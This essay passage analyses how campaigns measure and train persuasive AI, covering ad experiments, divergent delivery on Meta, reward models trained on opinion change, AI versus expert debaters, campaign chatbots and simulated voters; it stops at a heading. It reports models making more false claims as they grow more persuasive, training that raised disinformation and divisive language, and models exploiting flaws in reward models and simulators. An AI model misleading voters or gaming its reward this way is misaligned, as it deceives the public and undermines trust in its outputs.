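An advertiser could measure sales instead, but even very large experiments give imprecise answers. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 randomised experiments by large American retailers and financial firms. The firms spent $2.8 million on the advertising and shared their sales or new-account records. The median campaign reached more than a million people, and the data were better than most advertisers get.

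Lewis and Rao use the retailers' median figures to show the difficulty. The advertising costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of every dollar of sales as gross profit. The campaign must therefore raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even, and by 35 cents to earn a return of 25%. Sales over the period average only $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

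The sample-size formula for the letter experiment also works here, with 75² as the variance.

| What the retailer wants to know | Difference in sales per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a campaign with a 25% return raised sales at all | $0.35 | 720,000 |
| Whether it returned 25% or only broke even | $0.07 | 18 million |
| Whether it returned 10% or only broke even | $0.028 | 113 million |

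Records of past purchases can reduce these numbers, and Lewis and Rao used them where they could. Even so, only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and none could for a 10% return. The published version of the work, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reports that the median 95% confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. A retailer might learn, for example, only that its result was somewhere between losing half its money and making a healthy profit.

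These experiments ran between 2007 and 2011, and Lewis and Rao warn that the results may not apply to small firms or new products. Platforms can now run larger experiments. Burtch and colleagues also studied 3,204 lift tests, in which Meta withholds a campaign from a random group of users and measures how much the advertising adds. The tests averaged about 4.8 million people, which is more than enough to answer the first question in the table but far too few to answer the second.

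Retailers with full sales records are therefore no better able than political campaigns to detect small effects. Relative to the noise, a 35-cent rise in sales is about as hard to detect as a 0.23 percentage point rise in turnout when half the electorate votes. That turnout rise is slightly smaller than the average effect of an ordinary letter in a high-interest election.

### Different advertisements reach different people

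A platform's A/B test may also fail to show which message is better, because the two advertisements can reach different kinds of people.

Meta's system first divides users at random, so that each person can see only one of the two advertisements. But nobody sees every advertisement they are eligible for. Whenever there is space on a user's screen, Meta holds an automatic auction, and the winner depends partly on the advertiser's bid and partly on a prediction of how the user will respond. The prediction depends on the advertisement, so the system may show one mostly to older men and the other mostly to young women.

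Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this divergent delivery. They came across it in 2018, when they helped the city of Detroit test recruitment advertisements on Facebook. The city wanted to know which appeals would attract new kinds of applicants, and targeted every advertisement at people aged 18 to 40 living nearby. But women made up 52.2% of those who saw advertisements for domestic violence officers and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for patrol officers. The test also included two public service announcements, and the audience for one of them, which urged children to attend school, was 57.0% female.

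Those differences are modest, but Facebook reported only crude characteristics such as age and sex. Braun and Schwartz point out that the algorithm uses much more detailed information, so the audiences may have differed in ways the city couldn't see or correct for.

Uneven delivery can even make the worse message do better in a test. Suppose a party tests an advertisement about pensions against one about rents and counts how many viewers join its mailing list. The party has asked the platform to find people who will click, and the platform predicts that retirees will click on the pensions advertisement and students on the one about rents.

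| | Pensions | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Retirees who join after seeing it | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| Students who join after seeing it | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Share of its viewers who are retirees | 80% | 30% |
| All viewers who join | 3.4% | 2.2% |

The advertisement about rents works better than the one about pensions among both retirees and students. But the pensions advertisement wins the test easily because more of its viewers are retirees, who join more often whatever they see. Adding a group that sees no advertisement would show how much each one achieved among its own viewers, but, as Braun and Schwartz explain, it wouldn't make the two groups of viewers comparable.

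Burtch and colleagues, four of whom work for Meta, reply that the tests do what most advertisers need. An advertiser who plans to keep using Facebook wants to know how each version will perform there, with the audience Facebook finds for it. In the example, the party would get more sign-ups by running the pensions advertisement on the same settings. But the party would be wrong to conclude that it should talk about pensions in its leaflets and speeches. Academics can make the same mistake. Marketing researchers increasingly rely on these tools, and *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) criticises how they describe the results.

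Burtch and colleagues found that the problem is common in Meta's own data. They compared the viewers of different versions on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta's system uses to summarise each person's interests and behaviour. The gap was more than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, in 22% of the comparisons in A/B tests but only 0.16% of those in lift tests. Some of the gaps in the A/B tests arose because advertisers chose different audiences or budgets. But even when both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding, 14.4% of the gaps were that large in tests aimed at purchases and similar actions.

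Advertisers can reduce the problem by telling Meta to reach as many people as possible instead of looking for likely buyers, and by keeping every other setting the same. Burtch and colleagues found no sign of uneven delivery in tests that followed this setup very strictly, but only three of the 181,890 tests did. A search through two more years of data found another 17. Almost all the advertisers were therefore learning which combination of message and audience did best on Meta, not which message was more persuasive.

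The same problem may affect AdLlama. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in click rates between two texts to the wording, because everything else about the advertisement was the same. But Meta's system can show two texts to different people even when the intended audience is the same. The reward model may therefore have partly learned which texts the system shows to people who click a lot. The ten-week test would still be valid, because it assigned advertisers at random, but what the model learned would be less useful outside Facebook.

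### What this offers a political campaign

Online testing suits fundraising better than persuasion. Donations arrive within minutes and are what the campaign wants, so the campaign doesn't need a proxy for success. It can use an A/B test or a bandit algorithm to improve a request for money, even if it learns little about why one version works better.

A campaign that wants to persuade people may do worse by following clicks than by having no guide at all. The people most likely to click on a candidate's advertisement probably already support her. If the campaign asks the platform to maximise clicks, the platform will tend to find more of these people, and the campaign will favour the messages they enjoy. This may partly explain why Allcott and colleagues found that people mostly saw their own party's advertisements in 2020, although the campaigns' targeting may explain much of it.

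However, AdLlama's reward model could learn from any other result recorded for a large number of messages instead of clicks, such as how much each message changed people's answers in a survey.

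## Can AI systems be trained to persuade from the results of trials?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on changes of opinion instead of clicks. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each exchanged typed messages with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for one side of a political issue. The experiments covered 707 issues. People rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

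An effect of 10 points here means that people who talked to the model ended up, on average, 10 points further along the scale than the comparison group, not that one person in ten changed sides. The models argued about policies, and opinions on policies are probably easier to move than a choice between two candidates. Still, these conversations are well suited to learning by trial and error, because they are plentiful and each one produces a result within minutes.

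### Choosing the next reply

To build the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. The model read a conversation up to some point and learned to predict how much the whole conversation would change the person's opinion.

In later experiments, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. The persuading model itself never changed, whereas AdLlama's training used the reward model's scores to change how the language model wrote.

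As with a campaign's choice among ten advertisements, this method works well only if the replies differ and the reward model can identify the better ones. It raised the average effect of two versions of Llama, which anyone can download and modify, by 2.32 points. The smaller version improved from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. The average gain for commercial models such as GPT-4o was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think their method understates what a reward model could achieve, because all the candidate replies at each turn followed the same persuasion strategy.

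Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no detectable gain. One possible reason is that some of those conversations went well because the person was easy to persuade. The imitation training used only successes, whereas the reward model learned from a much wider range of conversations. And when the reward model ranked 12 replies to the same person, that person's openness to persuasion was the same for all of them.

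### Training, size, prompting and personalisation

The table compares the average gains from different ways of making a model more persuasive. The last column gives a 95% interval, or a p-value where Hackenburg and colleagues report no interval.

| Change | Gain in points | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with Llama models | 2.32 | p < 0.001 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 | p = 0.003 |
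| Imitation of successful conversations | 0.26 | p = 0.23 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, compared with the August 2024 version | 3.50 | p < 0.001 |

The largest gain in persuasiveness came from changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. This gain was larger than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the difference must come from later training, which outsiders can't inspect.

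Changing the prompt increased persuasiveness about as much as using the reward model did. The basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, had an average effect of 8.34 points. A prompt to use plenty of facts and evidence raised this to 10.60. Prompts to use some techniques that have worked for people, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic prompt. The researchers found the best prompt by comparing eight and keeping the most persuasive, which is also a simple form of learning by trial.

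Personalisation added little, even when the models knew a person's age, party, ideology and reasons for their opinion. Other studies of personalisation have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent in live debates but did better once it had some basic personal information, and another in which tailored political messages were no more effective than good generic ones.

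Conversation itself made more difference, and was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the larger experiments are probably the better guide.

When Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick out the most persuasive combinations of all these features, the effects were large, averaging 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. However, among the people they contacted again a month after those people had talked to GPT-4o, only 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

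### More claims and more errors

The most persuasive models were usually those that made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search to rate their accuracy. Professional fact-checkers who examined a sample largely agreed with both the counts and the ratings. When the researchers compared the eight prompts, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

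The models' claims were mostly accurate, and 81% scored above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. But accuracy fell as the models became more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, its claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Adding the reward model to the Llama models reduced the accurate share by about 2 percentage points. In the most persuasive conversations, the models made an average of 22 claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

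False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make up information. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims did not increase persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, said that lies are not more compelling than the truth. More likely, the models made false claims because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

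A reward model that predicts only changes of opinion would not penalise a claim for being false during training. A developer could add such a penalty, much as Meta penalised AdLlama for long texts, but a campaign that cared only about winning might not bother.

### Voters and candidates in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots can also change people's views of candidates. Their study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), reports experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election, the 2025 Polish presidential election and a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Each participant exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a chatbot.

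In the American experiment, 2,306 participants rated their support for the candidates from 0 to 100, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. They knew they were talking to an AI, and the median conversation lasted about six minutes. In conversations about policy, chatbots arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards her. Those arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards him. People in Canada and Poland also moved towards the candidate they had liked less.

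For comparison, the campaign advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested in 2016 moved candidate ratings by the equivalent of about 1.2 points on this scale. The pro-Harris chatbots' effect was about three times as large. The comparison is rough because the advertising figure covers everyone who watched, while the chatbot figure covers only the other candidate's supporters, who had more room to move.

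About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. If the American results faded at that rate, Trump supporters would still have been a little over one point closer to Harris. A one-point change in how warmly people rate a candidate will usually change far fewer than one vote in a hundred, though it could matter in a close election.

Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the effects would be the same in a real campaign. Vargiu and Nai add in their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, that chatbots can spread inaccuracies unevenly even when they are instructed to be truthful.

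### Expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people by comparing commercial models with several groups of human persuaders. In each conversation, a person or an AI argued for one of ten British policy positions. The people they were trying to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

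The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the ten issues, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A separate group of ordinary people had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.

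| Persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual outperformed AI by more than chance would explain. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments.

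The results for people are also relevant to learning from experience. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations, but the canvassers did no better than people who had won a place through about 13 practice conversations. Most of the canvassers' experience probably came from face-to-face fundraising, so it may not have helped them argue about policy in writing. Members of the same group also differed little in skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, far less than AI's lead over even the debaters.

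### Coaching and speed

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They also learned, for the first time, how much each of those conversations had changed the other person's opinion.

After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so it may not have risen at all. The gap between the debaters and the AI in the same experiment narrowed from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. Every debater who came back was coached, so the small improvement could also have come from practice.

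This was a weak test of learning by trial, because each debater had feedback on only about 20 conversations. Suppose a debater used two styles for ten conversations each, and people's changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 20 points. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 9 points, which would hide any plausible difference between the styles. A reward model can pool tens of thousands of conversations, while a debater has to learn mostly from her own.

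In the same experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while AI had written 294 words almost at once. Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points, and AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

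This suggests that AI won mainly because it supplied more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage. People also rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since slowing AI down changed more than the number of claims. Long, fast messages may also leave people less time to think of objections.

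If this explanation is right, the AI models in this study beat the debaters by writing faster and knowing more facts, not through skill gained by trial and error, as a chess program gains it from millions of games. The models followed a prompt that the earlier experiments had identified as the most effective, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not train them on the results of any conversations. Even so, a model that can match coached debating champions at their own speed is already a very good persuader.

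The best evidence that a model can improve through trials is still the reward model in the Levers experiments, and its gains for commercial models were small. But Hackenburg, Tappin and their co-authors trained the reward model only once. A developer who wanted a very persuasive system could train a better reward model on the conversations the first one guided, and repeat the process many times.

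In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and their colleagues contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated the same issues again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Most of AI's effect was gone, though it lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' effect. A reward model trained on opinions measured a few minutes after a conversation can't learn which arguments people will still find convincing ten months later.

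### Opinions and actions

AI also did better than the canvassers at raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a canvasser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

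Persuading people to act may take different skills from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

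The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but the worst way to get people to sign it. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. Opinions changed most among people who had not supported the cause before, while the effect on signing was largest among those who already supported it.

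A strategy's effect on opinions did not predict its effect on signing (r = 0.18). There was also no relationship in the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and prompt (r = 0.05). There were so few comparisons, and the effects on signing were so similar, that a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. But the poor result for information is a good reason to doubt that the arguments that best change minds are also the ones that best produce action.

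For a campaign, changes of opinion are therefore a proxy measure, though a better one than clicks. A reward model trained on them might help persuade undecided voters but do little to get supporters to the polls. A campaign could train a reward model directly on donations or petition signatures, which can follow within minutes of the conversation, but not on votes.

### Who will talk to a chatbot?

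Hackenburg and his co-authors could count on their participants' attention because they paid them. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections are finding out how many voters will talk to an AI without being paid. Companies give a chatbot a campaign's speeches and policies, text voters, and let the chatbot answer anyone who replies.

Vector Political, a Democratic firm that runs such chatbots, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. The firm's figures imply that about 1.2% of texts led to a conversation. The rate was slightly higher for Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, who had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%. Vector also says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, which would be far longer than the conversations in any of the experiments.

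Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats use technology, is less impressed. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, she says that rescuing channels that people already hate is not the best use of AI. A chatbot that works for a candidate may also be less convincing than one that seems neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

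*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates what it costs to persuade someone once a campaign has paid to get their attention. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, both chatbots and videos increased support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and about 5 points a month later.

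They then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisements on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column shows the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05, the 5-percentage-point gain that remained after a month. Video advertising cost $100 per person persuaded. The 2026 journal version gives almost the same figures, according to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026).

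These estimates make chatbots look better than they probably are. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would work as well in a real campaign as in their survey, but that a video would have only 1% of its survey effect, the lowest figure given by any of the 12 experts they consulted. The experts' median figure was 14%, which would cut the cost of video to about $7 per person persuaded. If chatbots also lost half their effect outside the survey, they would cost between $96 and $148. But Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more persuasive. A chatbot twice as persuasive would cost half as much per person persuaded.

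Finding enough people is harder still. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered $1, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 people. They would be spread across the country, though that many people in one close state could decide its result.

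### Learning from real voters

A national campaign could easily afford to pay participants for conversations to train a model on. At $2.39 each, the 56,283 conversations used to train the reward model in the Levers experiments would cost about $135,000. The UK AI Security Institute employs several of the researchers who studied expert persuaders, and it does not let them share most of the transcripts from that study. One reason is that somebody could use transcripts labelled with participants' changes of opinion to train persuasive models.

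Conversations with real voters are harder to learn from. Vector's 35,000 conversations are almost as many as trained the reward model, but developers can learn little about persuasion from a conversation unless somebody measures its effect. Convos, which supplies campaigns with chatbots, has its system score each voter's support from 0 to 100 during the conversation. These scores help a campaign decide whom to contact again, but a chatbot trained to raise them might only learn to get friendly answers.

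Randomly choosing whom to text would not help much either, because so few people reply. If each of Vector's conversations had the 5 percentage point effect that Chen and colleagues assume, the 3 million texts would win over about 1,750 people, or 0.06% of recipients. Detecting an effect that small would take about 11 million people in each group.

A campaign could learn much more by waiting until someone replies and then randomly assigning them to a persuasive chatbot or one that talks about something else, as Kalla and Broockman did with canvassers at the door. With 35,000 conversations split equally between the two, the campaign could use the voter register to reliably detect a difference in turnout of about 1.5 percentage points. To measure changes in how people vote, it would still have to get them to answer a survey.

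## Can simulated voters replace real people in trials?

Getting people to answer surveys is hard, so a campaign could ask a language model to answer as they would. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that some Republican campaigns already do this with software from Aaru, a company that creates pools of AI agents to stand in for voters. Staff can poll the agents about a candidate or an issue.

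If simulated voters answered as real people do, learning to persuade would become much more like learning chess. A developer could test a million messages overnight, train a model on the results, and survey real people only occasionally to check that the simulated voters still behaved like them.

### How a simulated voter works

Researchers build a simulated voter by writing a short profile of a person, such as a 52-year-old woman in Ohio who left school at 18 and leans Republican. They give a language model the profile, a campaign message and a survey question with its answer scale, and ask how this person would respond. They repeat this with hundreds of other profiles, chosen to match the population, and leave out the message for half of them. The difference between the average answers with and without the message is the predicted effect. They check this prediction against the effect measured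 in an experiment on real people.

Some profiles are much more detailed. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built theirs from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, according to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*. Their agents reproduced the interviewees' answers to a long-running American survey 85% as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would have matched 68%.

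A model can correctly predict that a woman dislikes a tax without being able to predict whether an advertisement would change her mind. Newer work on simulating individuals is also less encouraging. In September 2026, Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* described a study in which "digital twins" did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

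### Predicting the results of experiments

A campaign mostly needs to know how people respond on average, and language models predict that better than they predict individual responses. For the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate the participants. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones.

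The final version of the study, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in July 2026 and covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation of published results can't explain it. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that combining the two worked better than either alone.

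GPT-4 also predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. If it overestimated every effect by the same factor, a campaign could correct the predictions by halving them.

Other researchers have tested models on experiments outside surveys. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics publications. Those results were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. The model did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common subjects in politics.

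Extra training can improve the predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-14B, on responses from a collection of 210 experiments with 400,491 participants. In studies left out of this training, the model's predicted spread of answers was 26% closer to the real one than before, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. The original model's training data may still have included some of those studies, because their data were public.

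### Which of ten advertisements is best?

Simulated voters may be less useful for a campaign's message tests than a correlation of 0.85 suggests, because the 70 experiments covered many subjects. It is easier to tell a strong treatment from a useless one than to rank ten competent advertisements for the same candidate.

A simulator's correlation with real results depends on how much the true effects vary, as an invented example shows. If the true effects in a collection of experiments have a standard deviation of 5 points and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, its correlation with the truth is 5/√(5² + 3.1²), or 0.85. Ten presidential advertisements like those in the Swayable archive would have effects with a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. If the simulator's errors stayed as large, the correlation would fall to 0.11. Choosing the advertisement it ranked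 highest would then gain the campaign about 0.06 percentage points, less than the 0.09 points from the small, crude survey of 717 people per advertisement.

The errors in the ranking would probably be smaller, though, because some of the simulator's errors affect all ten advertisements alike and so don't change their order. For example, a simulator that overestimates how much voters care about pensions will overrate every advertisement about pensions. If shared errors make up nine tenths of the error variance, the correlation rises to 0.33 and the gain to 0.17 points.

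In the *Nature* study's second collection, which covered 15 megastudies (large experiments that test many treatments side by side), GPT-4's correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, describes the drop in accuracy as considerable. Matching experts may not help a campaign much, because the political practitioners studied by Broockman and colleagues were barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade.

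Asking more simulated voters averages out the random variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't correct the model's mistakes, because all voters simulated with that model share them.

Even a weak simulator could be useful if it let a campaign consider many more ideas. A simulator with a correlation of 0.33 could pick the ten most promising scripts out of a thousand. The campaign would then film these and test each on 4,000 real people with good background data. On average, the winner would be about 0.63 points better than a typical advertisement, compared with 0.36 points if the campaign had chosen the ten scripts at random. This assumes that the thousand scripts differ as much as the advertisements in the archive do, which may not be true if one language model writes them all.

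### Training on a simulated audience

A developer can also use simulated voters to train the model that writes the messages. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small, freely available language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model the biographies of 1,024 American congressional candidates and had it write two campaign statements for each candidate. A simulated audience of 20 voters, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the two statements and explained their choices. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the statements that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, each model also learned to predict the audience's explanations.

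Both statements were tested on the same audience, so a bad statement could not look good just because its audience was easy to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues may have had that problem when they trained models on successful conversations.

El and Zou tested the trained models on another 1,024 candidates. Their summary reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the rise came from Qwen. The table gives each model's results, first with an audience built from written biographies and then with one built from demographic details such as age, education and income.

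| Model and training | Gain, biographies | Disinformation, biographies | Gain, demographics | Disinformation, demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 2.4 pp | +22.3% | 4.0 pp | −12.0% |
| Qwen, choices and explanations | 3.0 pp | +26.8% | 4.9 pp | +7.9% |
| Llama, choices only | 4.2 pp | +26.2% | 5.5 pp | +2.0% |
| Llama, choices and explanations | 4.9 pp | +26.2% | 7.1 pp | +2.0% |

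The "vote share" is how often simulated voters preferred the trained model's statement to one its untrained version wrote for the same candidate. A gain of 4.9 points means they preferred the trained model's statement 54.9% of the time. They never chose between two candidates, so the figure does not directly measure votes.

The 22.3% increase is also relative. GPT-4o compared each statement with the candidate's biography and found disinformation in 5.70% of Qwen's statements before training and 6.97% afterwards. Chance could easily produce that difference, which is about 13 statements out of 1,024. All four increases with the first audience were similar in size, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the average change with the second audience was zero.

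The rise in populist language is more convincing because it occurred with both models, both kinds of training and both audiences. One statement changed from calling the candidate a defender of the Constitution to attacking the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. El and Zou had told the models to be truthful, but following that instruction would not have prevented this change.

El and Zou use the term "Moloch's Bargain" for giving up honesty to gain competitive success. Their results show that a model can gradually adopt more divisive language because an audience rewards it, even when nobody asks for it. Their evidence that training for votes makes a model lie more is weaker, because the effect disappeared when they described the audience differently.

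They checked only one of their results with people, and it was about sales, not elections. Participants saw two descriptions of a product and said which would make them more likely to buy it. They chose the trained Llama model's description 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. Such a close match is partly luck, since the 95% interval for the human figure runs from about 53% to 59%. But the result does show that a preference learned from a simulated audience can carry over to people.

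The result may not carry over to voters. Participants compared two texts side by side and did not buy anything. A voter usually sees one message at a time, knows things about the candidate that aren't in it, and may hear the opponent point out a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could penalise fabrications in a way their simulated audience could not.

### How a model exploits the simulator's mistakes

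A campaign that selects messages with a simulator tends to pick ones the simulator overrates. If a campaign in the earlier example simply aired whichever of the thousand scripts the simulator scored highest, the predicted advantage over the average script would be 3.4 points, but the true advantage would average only 0.36 points.

Training a model on simulated votes makes the simulation's errors a bigger problem. A campaign that selects from existing scripts is exposed only to the errors those scripts happen to trigger, but a model in training can find new errors to exploit. This happened with AdLlama when it was trained for too long, even though its reward model had learned from real clicks. El and Zou point out that a simulated audience may also prefer text that resembles its own writing, so a trained model could win votes by sounding like GPT-4o mini.

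In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) tested several ways of predicting human behaviour from language models' representations of text. The predictions often relied on accidental patterns that held in familiar experiments but failed in new ones, sometimes reversing the true relationship. Standard validation methods missed this. A simulator that predicts responses to last year's advertisements well may therefore be badly wrong about the strange advertisements a model produces after weeks of training against that simulator.

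### Too little disagreement

Simulated voters can also resemble one another too much. Bickley warns that they may understate disagreement and minority views. This can make a campaign overconfident. If the simulated answers have half the standard deviation of real ones, a campaign that uses them to calculate the sample size for a real test will recruit only a quarter of the people it needs.

Simulating voters can also hide the differences that matter for choosing whom to contact. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another. Working America's flyers in North Carolina seemed to produce such an interaction, winning over Black voters but putting off white voters.

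GPT-4's predictions in the *Nature* study were good across demographic groups overall, but somewhat better for white and Republican participants. A campaign that wants to win over another group would have less reason to trust the predictions, and real survey respondents are often hardest to find in small or unusual groups.

Simulated voters are also likely to be least reliable about events that have just happened, and many of a campaign's urgent questions are about such events. When a scandal breaks in October, a campaign can describe it in the prompt, but the model has no record of how people reacted to it, so its prediction must be based on older scandals.

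### Correcting a simulator with people

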